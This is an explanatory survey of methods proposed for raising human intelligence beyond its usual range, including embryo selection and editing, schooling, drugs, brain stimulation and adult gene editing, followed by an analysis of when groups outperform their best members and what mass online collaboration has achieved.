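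Genetic variants that affect intelligence can also affect other traits. Carmi Lab notes that a genetic tendency towards higher IQ is associated with a higher risk of anorexia and autism. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* argues, however, that most desirable traits are genetically correlated with each other, and that parents can select on many traits at once to avoid harmful trade-offs. Herasight compared its score with 20 psychological traits in children and found mostly beneficial associations, with no increase in autistic symptoms. These results are reassuring about a gain of five IQ points but provide little reassurance about a gain of 100, because none of the children in the data had the combination of variants that such a gain would require.

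In the 1920s and 1930s, the psychologist Robert Tryon bred one line of rats that learned a maze quickly and another that learned it slowly. Within about seven generations, the two lines' scores hardly overlapped. Lloyd Searle later found that the "bright" rats were not generally better at other tasks, because Tryon had bred for success in one maze. Selecting embryos for test scores could also fail in this way, by producing people who are very good at tests but not more intelligent in general.

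A better version of Tryon's experiment would provide the most useful evidence that could be gathered soon. Researchers could select animals by polygenic score until their predicted ability was far outside the original range, then test them and unselected animals on new kinds of problems. Suppose the selected animals were healthy and solved problems that no unselected animal could, and their advantage kept growing with their scores. This would show that genetic effects can keep adding up in a brain.

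A group of children predicted to gain 30 IQ points could show whether selecting and editing embryos works in humans, but children of average parents would then reach only about 130, a score many people already have. Evidence for gains far above today's range would have to come from healthy adults whose predicted ability exceeds anyone's on record. Since no IQ test extends that far, they would have to solve problems in several fields that the best specialists had failed to solve with the same tools and time.

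### Inequality, eugenics, consent and the law

Rich families would probably use these methods first. Visscher and colleagues modelled editing to prevent disease and found that it would increase inequality of risk at first, and reduce it only once more than half of the population had edited genomes. They suggest that governments could pay for editing and give priority to those at highest genetic risk. This would work better for disease than for intelligence, because one person's healthy heart doesn't harm anyone else, whereas part of the value of a high IQ is an advantage in competing for university places and jobs. Public funding would also have to reach most families, including those who don't need or want IVF.

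Eugenics, the past effort to improve a population's heredity, led many governments to sterilise people by force, and Nazi Germany used it to justify mass murder. Defenders of embryo selection and editing answer that parents would decide for themselves, with neutral advice and no state plan for what people should be like. This is a real difference, but parents may have little freedom even when the choice is legally theirs. A couple may feel obliged to select once other couples do, and Visscher and colleagues expect that countries might feel the same pressure from their rivals. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, adds that parents who have paid for an intelligent child may treat the child as a product and be disappointed if the child is ordinary.

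An embryo cannot consent to being selected or edited. The usual reply is that no child consents to the genes it gets from natural conception either. This reply works well for selection, which leaves the embryo's DNA unchanged. If the parents had chosen another embryo, they would have had a different child rather than the same child with different genes. The reply is weaker for editing, because doctors may add a harmful mutation to someone who would have lived without it, and who may pass it on.

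Iterated selection makes the problem of consent even more serious, because the first person born would carry the results of many generations of experiments. *In vitro eugenics* (Sparrow, 2013) called the procedure the deliberate breeding of human beings in vitro. The New Atlantis objected that, even after a single cycle, the child's genetic parents would be embryos that scientists had destroyed. The strength of this objection depends on the moral status of embryos. People who think an early embryo has a right to life will reject the procedure however well it works, while others may find it strange but harmless for a child to have embryos as genetic parents.

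Public support for testing embryos for intelligence ranged from 13% to 28% in the surveys collected in *Iterated embryo selection*. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that IVF itself had comparably low approval until the first IVF baby was born in 1978, after which opinion changed quickly. A healthy baby was good evidence that IVF worked, but it would be much weaker evidence that a procedure had raised intelligence, which takes years to test.

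The United States permits parents to choose embryos by predicted IQ. Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies* explains that British law allows embryo screening only to prevent serious disease. A 2026 review, *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, reports that professional societies say polygenic screening is not ready for clinical use. Ishii wants governments to consider prohibiting polygenic screening, perhaps with later exceptions for serious diseases that begin in adulthood.

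Editing faces stricter rules. Since 2015 the US Congress has repeatedly barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In May 2025, three organisations representing gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium. Two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced plans that year to develop embryo editing, saying they aimed to prevent disease. Anyone trying to raise intelligence would need the same techniques, such as accurate edits and reliable checks on an embryo's DNA. Visscher and colleagues cite a survey in which 64% of respondents in India favoured using heritable editing for intelligence, far more than in any other country surveyed, so other countries may not match a ban in one country.

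## Raising the intelligence of living adults

Embryo selection and editing cannot help anyone already born, and the first children would take about twenty years to grow up. A treatment for adults could raise intelligence much sooner. As before, the benchmark is the most intelligent people who have ever lived. Leaving aside help from AI, schooling is the best-supported way to raise anyone's test scores, and each extra year raises adults' scores by a few IQ points at most.

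### Schooling

Intelligent people tend to stay in education longer, so comparing graduates with everyone else cannot show how education affects intelligence. In *How much does education improve intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined data on 615,812 participants from 28 studies that tried to avoid this problem in three ways.

| Comparison | Average age at the final test | Gain per extra year |
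|---|---|---|
| Children born just before or after the cut-off date for starting school | 10 | 5.2 IQ points |
| People who grew up before or after a change in the law on compulsory schooling | 48 | 2.1 IQ points |
| People with different amounts of education, adjusting for an earlier test | 63 | 1.2 IQ points |

The largest gain is the least relevant to adults. Nearly half of the tests in those studies covered reading, arithmetic or other subjects that schools teach directly, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that checked whether the gains lasted into adulthood. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) also found a large effect among 6,567 children, but they were only nine to eleven years old. Two years of school made more difference to their scores than inequalities in family background or in polygenic scores.

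Changes in schooling laws provide better evidence about adults. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different areas. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports that each extra year added 3.7 IQ points on average among more than 100,000 men tested at 19. But such laws only affect people who would otherwise have left school early, so we cannot infer from them what another year would do for someone who already has a degree.

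The third comparison does include university education, but it probably overstates the benefit. Suppose two children both score 110, one because she had a bad day and the other because he guessed well. She is more likely to go to university and to score higher as an adult, so a difference that existed all along looks like an effect of university. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues, 2024) corrected for this error and for the coarse scale of the adult test, using data from one large British study. The estimated gain fell to 0.4 points per year of higher education, or 1.6 points for a four-year degree, and the first two years seemed to help most.

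More schooling is therefore unlikely to take anyone beyond the human range, which already includes people who spent twenty years in education.

### The Flynn effect

A higher test score doesn't always mean a proportionate gain in ability. During the twentieth century, average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries, a trend called the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn. At that rate, scores rise 24 points in eighty years, so an average person from the start of that period would score 76 by the standards of the end. That is close to 70, the usual threshold for intellectual disability, yet most adults of the 1920s were not intellectually disabled.

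The gains were largest on tests of abstract reasoning, such as completing patterns, and smaller on vocabulary and arithmetic. Flynn thought that modern schools and jobs had taught people to sort things into abstract categories. If an examiner asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, someone in 1900 might have answered that people use dogs to hunt rabbits. A modern adult is more likely to answer that both are mammals, which earns more marks. This habit is useful, especially in science, but it doesn't improve every kind of thinking equally.

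Scores have since fallen in some countries. In Norway, scores on the army's test declined among men born after the mid-1970s. The decline also appeared between brothers, so a change in who had children cannot explain it. Upbringing, schooling or familiarity with tests must have changed, though researchers disagree about which mattered most.

The Flynn effect is still the best evidence that the environment can shift a whole population's scores a long way. But shifting the average is easier than raising the maximum, because part of the gain can come from removing harm. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, a survey on LessWrong, TsviBT (2024) says, for example, that ending lead poisoning should be a priority but would not greatly raise humanity's highest level of intelligence.

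### Training working memory

People use working memory to hold information in mind while they work with it, for instance when adding two numbers in their heads. People with good working memory tend to do well on reasoning tests, so psychologists hoped that training working memory would improve reasoning.

*Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* describes a meta-analysis of 87 studies of memory training. Trained people beat a control group by about 0.8 standard deviations on tasks like those they had practised, equivalent to 12 points on the IQ scale. On other memory tasks, the advantage was about 0.3 standard deviations, or 4.5 points. On tests of verbal and nonverbal ability, reading comprehension and arithmetic, it averaged less than 0.1, or under 1.5 points.

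*Working memory training in healthy young adults* reports a randomised trial in adults aged 18 to 40. For six weeks, one group trained working memory online, another trained processing speed, and a third did no training. Both training groups improved on their own exercises and scored higher on several intelligence tests, but the untrained group's test scores rose about as much, probably because everyone was taking the tests for the second time. Without the untrained group, researchers could easily have mistaken the higher scores for a gain in ability from the training.

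The meta-analysis covered courses of around ten hours, far less than a year of school, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from thousands of hours. But the short courses give almost no reason to expect that the benefits of a longer one would spread to other tasks. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* draws the same conclusion from research that pooled several meta-analyses.

### Smart drugs

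Some healthy people take prescription drugs hoping to think better. The most popular include methylphenidate and amphetamine, stimulants used to treat attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and modafinil, which treats excessive sleepiness.

The clearest benefit in healthy people is to memory. *The impact of neuroscience on society*, a 2015 review, concluded that amphetamine and methylphenidate improve learning, mainly when people must recall or recognise the material after a delay. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* cites a meta-analysis of methylphenidate trials that found some effect on memory but no significant improvement in attention or executive function, which includes planning and self-control.

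Remembering more is useful, but it doesn't show that someone can solve harder problems. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) tested problem-solving directly in *Not so smart?*. At each of four sessions, held at least a week apart, they gave 40 adults aged 18 to 35 a single dose of methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who had taken what.

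In each session the participants tried to pack a knapsack with the most valuable set of items it could carry. Choosing the items with the highest value per kilogram doesn't always work. Suppose the knapsack holds 10 kilograms, and the choice is between one item that weighs 6 kilograms and is worth 12 dollars, and two that each weigh 5 kilograms and are worth 9 dollars. The first item has the highest value per kilogram, but taking it leaves no room for either of the others, which together are worth 18 dollars. With more items, there are soon too many combinations to check one by one.

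The drugs made people work harder but less well. On methylphenidate, participants spent almost as long on the easiest problems as on the hardest ones after a placebo. They also moved more items in and out of the knapsack on either stimulant, but the increase on modafinil was not statistically significant. With all three drugs, each move added less value. The drugs did not significantly change how often participants found the best solution, which was about half the time, but the average value of their final choices was slightly lower.

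Bowman and colleagues think the drugs increase motivation but make people less systematic, since the first full knapsack participants tried was further from the best one. *The Dark Side of “Smart Drugs”*, a 2025 review, also describes research in which methylphenidate made students more interested in monotonous tasks such as mathematical exercises. Greater motivation might help more with a week of dull work than with a puzzle limited to four minutes. The trial also tested only single doses, so regular users might respond differently.

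The most discouraging result is that people whose moves were more productive than average after a placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while weaker performers tended to rise above it. With only 40 participants, the size of this reversal is uncertain. But anyone who goes beyond the human range of intelligence will probably start near the top of it, and these drugs seem to help people there the least.

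### Brain stimulation

Transcranial direct current stimulation sends a weak electric current through the skull to make the brain area beneath more excitable. Anyone can buy a device or build one at home. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes a 2013 experiment by Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh in which stimulating one area helped people learn a new set of numbers but made it harder for them to use that knowledge automatically. Stimulating a different area had the opposite effects. Other researchers have found similar trade-offs in mental calculation and visual attention. If these trade-offs are typical, researchers who measure only the skill they hope to improve will miss what the stimulation makes worse.

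Transcranial magnetic stimulation applies magnetic pulses to the brain. TsviBT speculates that it might remove inhibitions but doubts it would raise the limit on insight, because people sometimes reach their best thinking without the stimulation.

An argument known as Algernon's law, after the laboratory mouse in a story by Daniel Keyes, may explain why simple boosts have disappointed. Evolution would probably have already made any small change to the brain that raised our ancestors' intelligence without a disadvantage, so a change that evolution could have made but didn't probably has one. The argument has exceptions, because some old disadvantages no longer matter. A brain that burned more energy would have been dangerous in a famine but would not be a problem for people with plenty of food. Natural selection also removes slightly harmful gene variants slowly and incompletely, so everyone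 carries many of them. The argument is therefore stronger against a pill or an electric current than against changing thousands of variants at once.

### Editing genes in adult brain cells

*Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (2023), by the pseudonymous LessWrong writers GeneSmith and kman, proposes raising adults' intelligence by editing genes throughout the living brain. They estimate that about 20,000 common variants affect intelligence. They would replace the unfavourable ones using newer versions of CRISPR that make fewer errors because they don't cut both strands of the DNA.

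They expect each edit to do much less in an adult than in an embryo:

- About half of the intended edits would succeed in an average brain cell.
- An edit would have about half its usual effect, because some genes matter mainly while the brain is developing.
- Their tools could reach about 90% of the variants.
- About 98% of the variants lie outside the parts of DNA that code for proteins, and only those seem safe to edit.
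- Unintended changes to the DNA would cancel about 5% of the benefit.

Multiplying these gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.21. At the usual estimate of 0.2 IQ points each, 2,500 edits would add 500 points in an embryo if the effects kept adding up, and about 105 in an adult. In GeneSmith and kman's model, 2,500 edits likewise add over 100 points, provided researchers first collect DNA and test results from three million people. With the data available in 2023, they thought embryo editing could add at most about 30 points, which implies about 6 for adults.

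The second assumption is the most doubtful. One gene that helps young neurons move into place is about 80 times less active at age 27 than at its peak before birth, and editing it in an adult would probably do little. GeneSmith and kman reply that about 84% of genes are active somewhere in the adult brain. Editing an active gene could change how a cell works, but the cell would still be part of a network that formed in childhood. A reviewer of the post guessed that adult editing might keep only 1% to 20% of the usual effect instead of half, which would reduce the estimated gain from 105 points to between 2 and 42.

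Delivery is the main practical obstacle. A gene editor has to reach most of the brain's cells, which GeneSmith and kman put at about 200 billion, and a needle would mostly treat the cells near its tip. They propose instead to pack the editor into lipid nanoparticles, the tiny bubbles of fat that carried the genetic instructions in some COVID-19 vaccines, and inject them into the bloodstream. Most of these particles get stuck in the liver. The rest must cross the blood-brain barrier, a layer of cells that keeps most large molecules out of the brain. Researchers have carried cancer drugs across it by coating particles with a molecule the barrier lets through, but those drugs were meant for the brain's supporting cells, and neurons might need a different coating. Viruses are good at entering cells, but the immune system learns to destroy them, which makes repeated doses difficult.

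Repeated doses would probably be necessary. GeneSmith and kman had found at most 31 different sites edited in a single human cell, and that was in a laboratory cell type that is unusually easy to edit. Under their assumptions, 31 edits would add about 1.3 IQ points. They gave themselves a 10% chance of having a treatment ready for human testing within five years.

TsviBT's optimistic upper limit for adult editing is a gain of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. A 45-point gain would raise someone's IQ from 160 to 205, slightly above the highest score expected among eight billion people. Editing is therefore one of the few proposals for adults that could, in theory, take someone past the human range. TsviBT still prefers genetic methods for future children. *SFF’s HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I’d like to see* (April 2026) restates that preference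 but acknowledges that these methods cannot benefit people who are already alive.

### Adding neural tissue

Surgeons could also try to give the brain more cells. TsviBT describes growing over 100 million neurons in a laboratory and transplanting them. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, so adding 100 million would increase the total by about 0.1%, though the increase would be proportionally larger in any one region that received them all.

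The obstacle is connecting the new cells to the brain. A transplanted neuron is useful only if it forms the right connections, and wrong ones could make the brain work worse. Human brain tissue grown in a laboratory has connected with the brains of living mice, so some integration is possible. But biologists cannot yet grow neurons of high enough quality, and the surgery would be risky. Thinking may also depend more on long-distance connections between brain regions than on the number of neurons, in which case even a perfectly connected local graft would help little.

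Healthy mice given grafts of human glial cells, which support neurons, learned faster than ordinary mice. Grafts of mouse glial cells had no such effect, which suggests that the improvement came from some property of human cells rather than from having more cells. People already have human glial cells, so grafting more might not make them learn faster.

Another possibility is to treat the adult brain with signalling molecules that make it learn like a child's. Surgeons would not have to connect new cells, but researchers would first have to identify the right molecules. Childhood learning also depends on connections that the brain later prunes, and the molecules may not restore them.

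### A trial that would change the answer

No known method moves healthy adults beyond the ordinary human range. A method that could do so should be easy to detect, even in a small trial. Reliably detecting a gain of 3 IQ points takes about 800 people, half of them in a control group, but 20 people would almost always be enough to detect a gain of 30 points. The studies of working-memory training and the trial of smart drugs were therefore large enough to reveal a dramatic improvement, though they may have been too small to reveal a slight one.

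Adult gene editing has had no such test. GeneSmith and kman suggest trying it in cows after mice, because good polygenic scores already exist for milk production. If the edited cows produced more milk, that would show that many small edits can change a trait in a grown animal, but not that they can improve a brain whose connections have already formed. Making adult rats much better at solving unfamiliar problems would be stronger evidence of that.

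If the treatment also proved safe in people with a serious brain disease, researchers could randomly assign healthy volunteers who were already outstanding in their fields to receive either it or a placebo. As in the test for genetically enhanced adults, both groups would try to solve problems from several fields that had defeated the best specialists, and judges who didn't know who had received the treatment would check the solutions. The answer would change if the treated group solved many of these problems and the placebo group almost none, and if the treated group could do the same with new problems a year later.

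## When a group is smarter than its members

A group might exceed the ordinary human range of intelligence even if none of its members is biologically enhanced. Vinge's networks, the global brain and teams of AI agents all depend on this possibility, and their supporters tend to assume that adding minds adds intelligence. Simple mathematics shows when it does. The test here is the best-member threshold, which requires a group to do better than its most able member would alone.

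### Majority votes

The oldest result is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, it concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority vote. It assumes the voters are competent, meaning each is more likely to be right than wrong, and independent, meaning one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

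Suppose each voter is independently right 60% of the time. Among three voters, the chance that all are right is 21.6% and the chance that exactly two are right is 43.2%, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. A majority of 101 such voters is right about 98% of the time. But adding voters makes the majority less accurate if each voter is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

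On these assumptions, 101 mediocre judges outperform an expert who is right 90% of the time, though not one who is right 99% of the time. The doubtful assumption is independence, which Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call "notoriously violated". Jurors hear the same witnesses, so a convincing liar can mislead all of them at once. Suppose each juror has a 60% chance of being right in the nine trials out of ten where the evidence points to the truth, and a 40% chance in the tenth, where the evidence is misleading. One juror is then right 58% of the time and a majority of 101 about 88% of the time, but no jury, however large, can do better than 90%. This fits Dietrich and Spiekermann's replacement for Condorcet's theorem, in which large groups are fallible but do better than small ones.

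Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, also argue that competence and independence are in tension. Training can increase competence while reducing independence. Doctors who learned from the same textbook are better at diagnosis than people who never read it, but they will all repeat its mistakes.

### Averages

When a question has a number as its answer, a group can average its members' guesses. The squared error of that average equals the mean squared error of the individual guesses minus their spread, which is the mean squared distance of the guesses from the average. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) calls this the diversity prediction theorem and credits it partly to a 2007 book by the social scientist Scott Page. It is an identity, so it holds for any set of guesses. Each person's error is the difference between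 their guess and the average plus the difference between the average and the truth. When we square these errors and add them up, the cross terms cancel because the guesses' differences from their average sum to zero.

If the true value is 100 and three people guess 80, 110 and 140, their squared errors are 400, 100 and 1,600, with a mean of 700. The average guess is 110, and the mean squared distance of the guesses from it is 600. The squared error of the average guess is therefore 700 − 600 = 100. When members disagree, the squared error of their average guess is always smaller than the mean of their own squared errors. In this example, though, the group only ties with its best member, who also guessed 110.

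To beat its best member, a crowd needs errors in opposite directions that nearly cancel. If the true value is 100, guesses of 80, 110 and 116 average 102, which is closer than any of them. Guesses of 110, 120 and 130 are all too high, so their average is worse than the lowest guess. Disagreement alone doesn't make the average more accurate. Changing guesses of 80, 110 and 140 to 80, 110 and 170 raises their variance from 600 to 1,400, but it also raises the mean squared error of the individual guesses from 700 to 1,800 and the squared error of the average from 100 to 400.

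### Shared errors

Larger crowds cancel more errors only if the errors differ. Let s² be the variance of one member's error and r the correlation between any two members' errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they always match. If everyone is equally accurate and nobody is biased in one direction over many questions, the variance of the average of n members is:

s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

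The second part shrinks as the group grows, but the first part stays the same. The average estimate of n independent members would have a variance of s²/n, so we can calculate how many independent members a correlated group is worth.

| Members | Worth at r = 0 | Worth at r = 0.2 | Worth at r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 1.25 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 1.25 |

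When members' errors have a correlation of 0.2, a crowd of any size is at most as accurate as 5 independent members. At 0.8, the limit is 1.25 members. Five people whose errors correlate at 0.2 are more accurate than a million whose errors correlate at 0.8. An organiser who already has a few dozen members gains far more by finding people who make different mistakes than by recruiting more of the same kind. The limit could be especially severe for AI, because copies of one model are likely to share many of their errors.

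### Seeing other people's answers

Connecting people lets them share what they know, but it can also make their errors more alike. Lorenz and colleagues tested this with 144 students in Zurich, in groups of twelve. Each student sat alone at a computer and gave five estimates for each of six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. For two of the questions the students saw no one else's answers, for two they saw the group's average after each round, and for two they saw everyone's estimates. They earned money only for accurate estimates, so nobody had a financial reason to conform.

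The method of averaging mattered even for the students' first guesses, which they made before seeing anyone else's. Switzerland had 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, but the ordinary average of the guesses was 2,644, because a few people guessed far too high. The geometric mean, which gives very large guesses less weight, was 132. Across all the questions, the ordinary average was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess in only 21% of cases. When Lorenz and colleagues worked with logarithms instead, which amounts to using the geometric mean, the figure was 77%.

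In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, students' estimates became more similar once they could see others' answers, but the error of the group's average hardly changed. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, and the students became more confident. The researchers concluded that even mild social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowds.

The diversity identity suggests a less gloomy reading. If the spread falls while the error of the average stays the same, the average individual error must have fallen. So the students did learn from each other, even though their collective estimate did not improve. The main danger is to outsiders, such as a minister who consults twelve experts and treats their agreement as twelve independent pieces of evidence.

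Other results are more favourable to communication. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) questions the finding of Lorenz and colleagues, citing earlier research in which people became more accurate when they received statistics or arguments from the rest of the group. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect depends on how far a few people dominate the network and how the first estimates are distributed. In the Zurich experiment, for example, most students guessed too low, but a few enormous guesses made the average they saw too high, and seeing it pulled the group slightly towards the truth.

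### Whether diversity beats ability

Voting and averaging combine finished answers, but people can also build on each other's partial solutions. Lu Hong and Scott Page claimed in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) that, under certain conditions, a team chosen at random beats a team of the best performers.

In Hong and Page's simulation, the task is to find the highest value among 2,000 points in a circle, each with a random value. Each problem solver uses a list of three different step lengths from 1 to 20, such as 12, 4 and 13. That solver checks the point 12 places ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then tries 4 places, then 13, and repeats the list until no step leads higher. There are 6,840 such solvers. Team members take turns, and *The Logic of Diversity* explains that each starts where the last one stopped. Teams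 of ten random solvers found higher values on average than a team of the ten that did best alone. Hong and Page argued that the best performers tend to be similar, so they get stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also offered a theorem, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson considers trivial in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*. After she corrected an error, the theorem's assumptions guaranteed that any one solver sometimes fails, that all the different solvers together always succeed, and that many copies of one solver do no better than a single copy. Suppose there are six kinds of solver and unlimited copies of each. Fifty drawn at random will almost certainly include all six kinds, so they will succeed. The best fifty out of 10,000 will almost certainly all be copies of the best kind, so they will sometimes fail. The random group wins because of how Hong and Page set up the contest.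 The theorem has no bearing on hiring, because an employer cannot choose from thousands of identical copies of each applicant.

Thompson's objection to the theorem is decisive, but her case against the simulation is weaker. She reproduced its result but argued that the random team benefited from randomness, which improves many computer algorithms, rather than from diversity. As evidence, she built teams with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity, and these did worse than the median random team. But that measure treats the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different, although both use the same steps. In Thompson's run, the ten best solvers used only ten different step lengths, and three of them used 6, 10 and 17 in different orders. A random team she lists used 19 different step lengths. A team gets stuck only where none of its steps leads higher, so the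 random team had more ways to avoid getting stuck. This is close to Hong and Page's original intuition, though their measure doesn't capture it.

This result is still far from a rule for choosing teams. The simulation's values are random, so there is no particular reason for a step that works well in one place to work in another, and "ability" in the simulation has little in common with expertise. When neighbouring points have similar values, as similar designs or treatments often do, teams of the best performers can do better than diverse teams. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated the models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models don't reliably show when. Unlike real teams, the simulated teams also agree immediately on which of two solutions is better and pass on their work without effort.

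### The cost of coordination

A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 possible links between pairs of members. Five people have 10 links, 50 have 1,225 and 1,000 have 499,500. Doubling a large group roughly quadruples the number of links, but only doubles the hours its members can spend maintaining them.

Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and must spend half an hour of that time talking to each colleague. In a group of ten, each person spends 4.5 hours talking, which leaves the group 355 hours for other work. That total peaks at 820 hours with about 40 people. Beyond that, each new member takes more working time from the others than he or she adds, and in a group of 81, talking fills the whole week.

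Organisations avoid this by leaving out most of the links. If 81 people form nine teams of nine, and only the team leaders talk across teams, there are 360 links instead of 3,240. But information then has to pass through the leaders, and Hanson's point about subordinates who hide bad news applies at every level. Alternatively, everyone can work on a shared record, which needs only one link per person. Many online projects do this, but it works only if contributors can understand each other's changes without discussing each one.

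### The collective intelligence factor

Some groups may work together better than others. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, asked whether a group that does well on one task also tends to do well on others, as individuals do on IQ tests. They gave 40 groups of three tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation. A single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' results, within the 30–50% typical of individual intelligence tests. A group's score on this factor, known as *c*, correlated at 0.52 with its later performance at draughts against a computer.

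A second study, of 152 groups of two to five people, found a similar factor, which accounted for 44% of the variation. Across both studies, *c* correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). Groups scored higher if their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26), and lower if a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because the women did better on the eye test. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c*.

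If this is right, a group could become more capable at many tasks by working together better, without more intelligent members, which is much of what Vinge hoped for from networks. But Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples from four studies and concluded that the data did not support a general factor explaining much of the variation across a wide range of tasks. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*.

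Replications have not settled the argument. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reports that Woolley and her co-authors had reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt had partly or completely failed. In one independent study, a group's success at running an imaginary sweet factory correlated at only 0.02 with its success at brainstorming. Over eight samples, Rowe and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.26 between *c* and performance on a separate task, half the original figure for draughts. The members' average IQ was an even weaker predictor in the studies that measured it (0.06), though earlier meta-analyses of group performance had put that correlation at 0.28. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect such relationships reliably.

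Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. How a group worked together predicted the factor best, followed by members' individual skill and then the group's composition. This is the best evidence for *c*, but it isn't independent, since Woolley and her original co-author Thomas Malone were among the researchers. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, have since proposed a more complicated structure with separate factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning. The original explanation is also in doubt, because *High-performing teams* reports no significant link between collective intelligence and turn-taking, the eye test or the share of women, although with 85 students it could easily have missed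 a modest effect.

*c* measures how groups perform relative to other groups, so even a well-established *c* would not show that groups outthink their best members. In the second 2010 study, 63 people did the architectural design task alone. Woolley and colleagues used these solo results to show that individual intelligence predicts solo performance, not to test whether the groups produced better designs.

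### Which tasks gain from numbers

Adding people to a group helps most when only one of them needs to succeed and everyone can recognise the success. If each programmer independently has a 1% chance of finding a particular bug, 100 programmers have a 63% chance that at least one of them finds it, and 300 have a 95% chance. If they had to vote on the answer, the one who was right would be outvoted. A network can therefore be very good at problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as code that either runs or crashes, and poor at equally hard problems where people can't tell a good answer from a persuasive one.

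Larger groups also do better at work that can be divided into parts, such as designing an airliner. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours in total, so no individual, however intelligent, could finish a design that takes a million hours. A group can, but someone has to divide the work sensibly and make the parts fit together, which may be harder than any other task in the project.

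A long chain of reasoning gains much less from adding people. If each step of a proof depends on the one before, a thousand mathematicians can try different first steps at the same time, but they can't work out the twentieth step before the nineteenth.

Adding people makes a project more likely to fail when every member has to succeed. If ten people each do their part correctly 95% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result, the project works 60% of the time. With 100 people it works 0.6% of the time. Large projects succeed because people test each other's parts and repair the faulty ones, so a bigger group has to spend more of its effort finding mistakes.

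## What mass online collaboration has achieved

Since the 1990s, large groups of strangers have worked together online on chess, software, protein structures and theorems. Vinge hoped that networks would make the public a superhuman intellect, and these projects come closest to testing that hope. Several groups have outperformed what their best member would have done alone, and a few have outperformed the best existing organisations at one task. None has sped up its own improvement in the way Good's intelligence explosion requires.

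### From a chess match to a protein puzzle

| Project | Task | Contributors | Time | Result | Thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux (since 1991) | Build the core of an operating system | More than 15,000 programmers between 2005 and 2017 | Still going | Runs all 500 of the fastest supercomputers | Best-member and organisation |
| Kasparov against the World (1999) | Beat the world chess champion | More than 50,000 voters | Four months | Lost in 62 moves | Best-member, probably |
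| Wikipedia (since 2001) | Write an encyclopaedia | More than 100,000 people a month on the English edition | Still going | About 7 million articles in English | Both, for breadth but not accuracy |
| Galaxy Zoo (2007) | Sort about 900,000 galaxies by shape | About 150,000 volunteers | One year | More than 50 million classifications | Both, by volume of work |
| DARPA's balloon search (2009) | Find ten weather balloons across the United States | About 4,400 on the winning team | Under nine hours | Found all ten | Best-member, and probably organisation |
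| Foldit (2011) | Work out the shape of a viral enzyme | Three players did the decisive work | Three weeks | A model good enough to solve the structure | Both, on this problem |

In a 1999 chess game, Garry Kasparov's opponents chose each move by vote after reading advice from four young players. One of the four, 15-year-old Irina Krush, kept a public tree of analysis for much of the game. In *Update on the polymath project*, Nielsen describes this tree as a key reference point for the team's decisions. It also let people join late, since only the current position matters in chess. The team was probably stronger than Krush would have been alone, but Kasparov won.

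Linux has a hierarchy of maintainers, each responsible for one part of the code, with its founder, Linus Torvalds, at the top. Companies pay most of the programmers, so its success is better evidence of what rival firms can build together than of what volunteers can. In 2005 Torvalds wrote Git, a program that tracks changes from many contributors, because Linux needed one. Git is the closest any of the six projects came to self-improvement, but it was a single gain rather than a series in which each gain brought the next one sooner.

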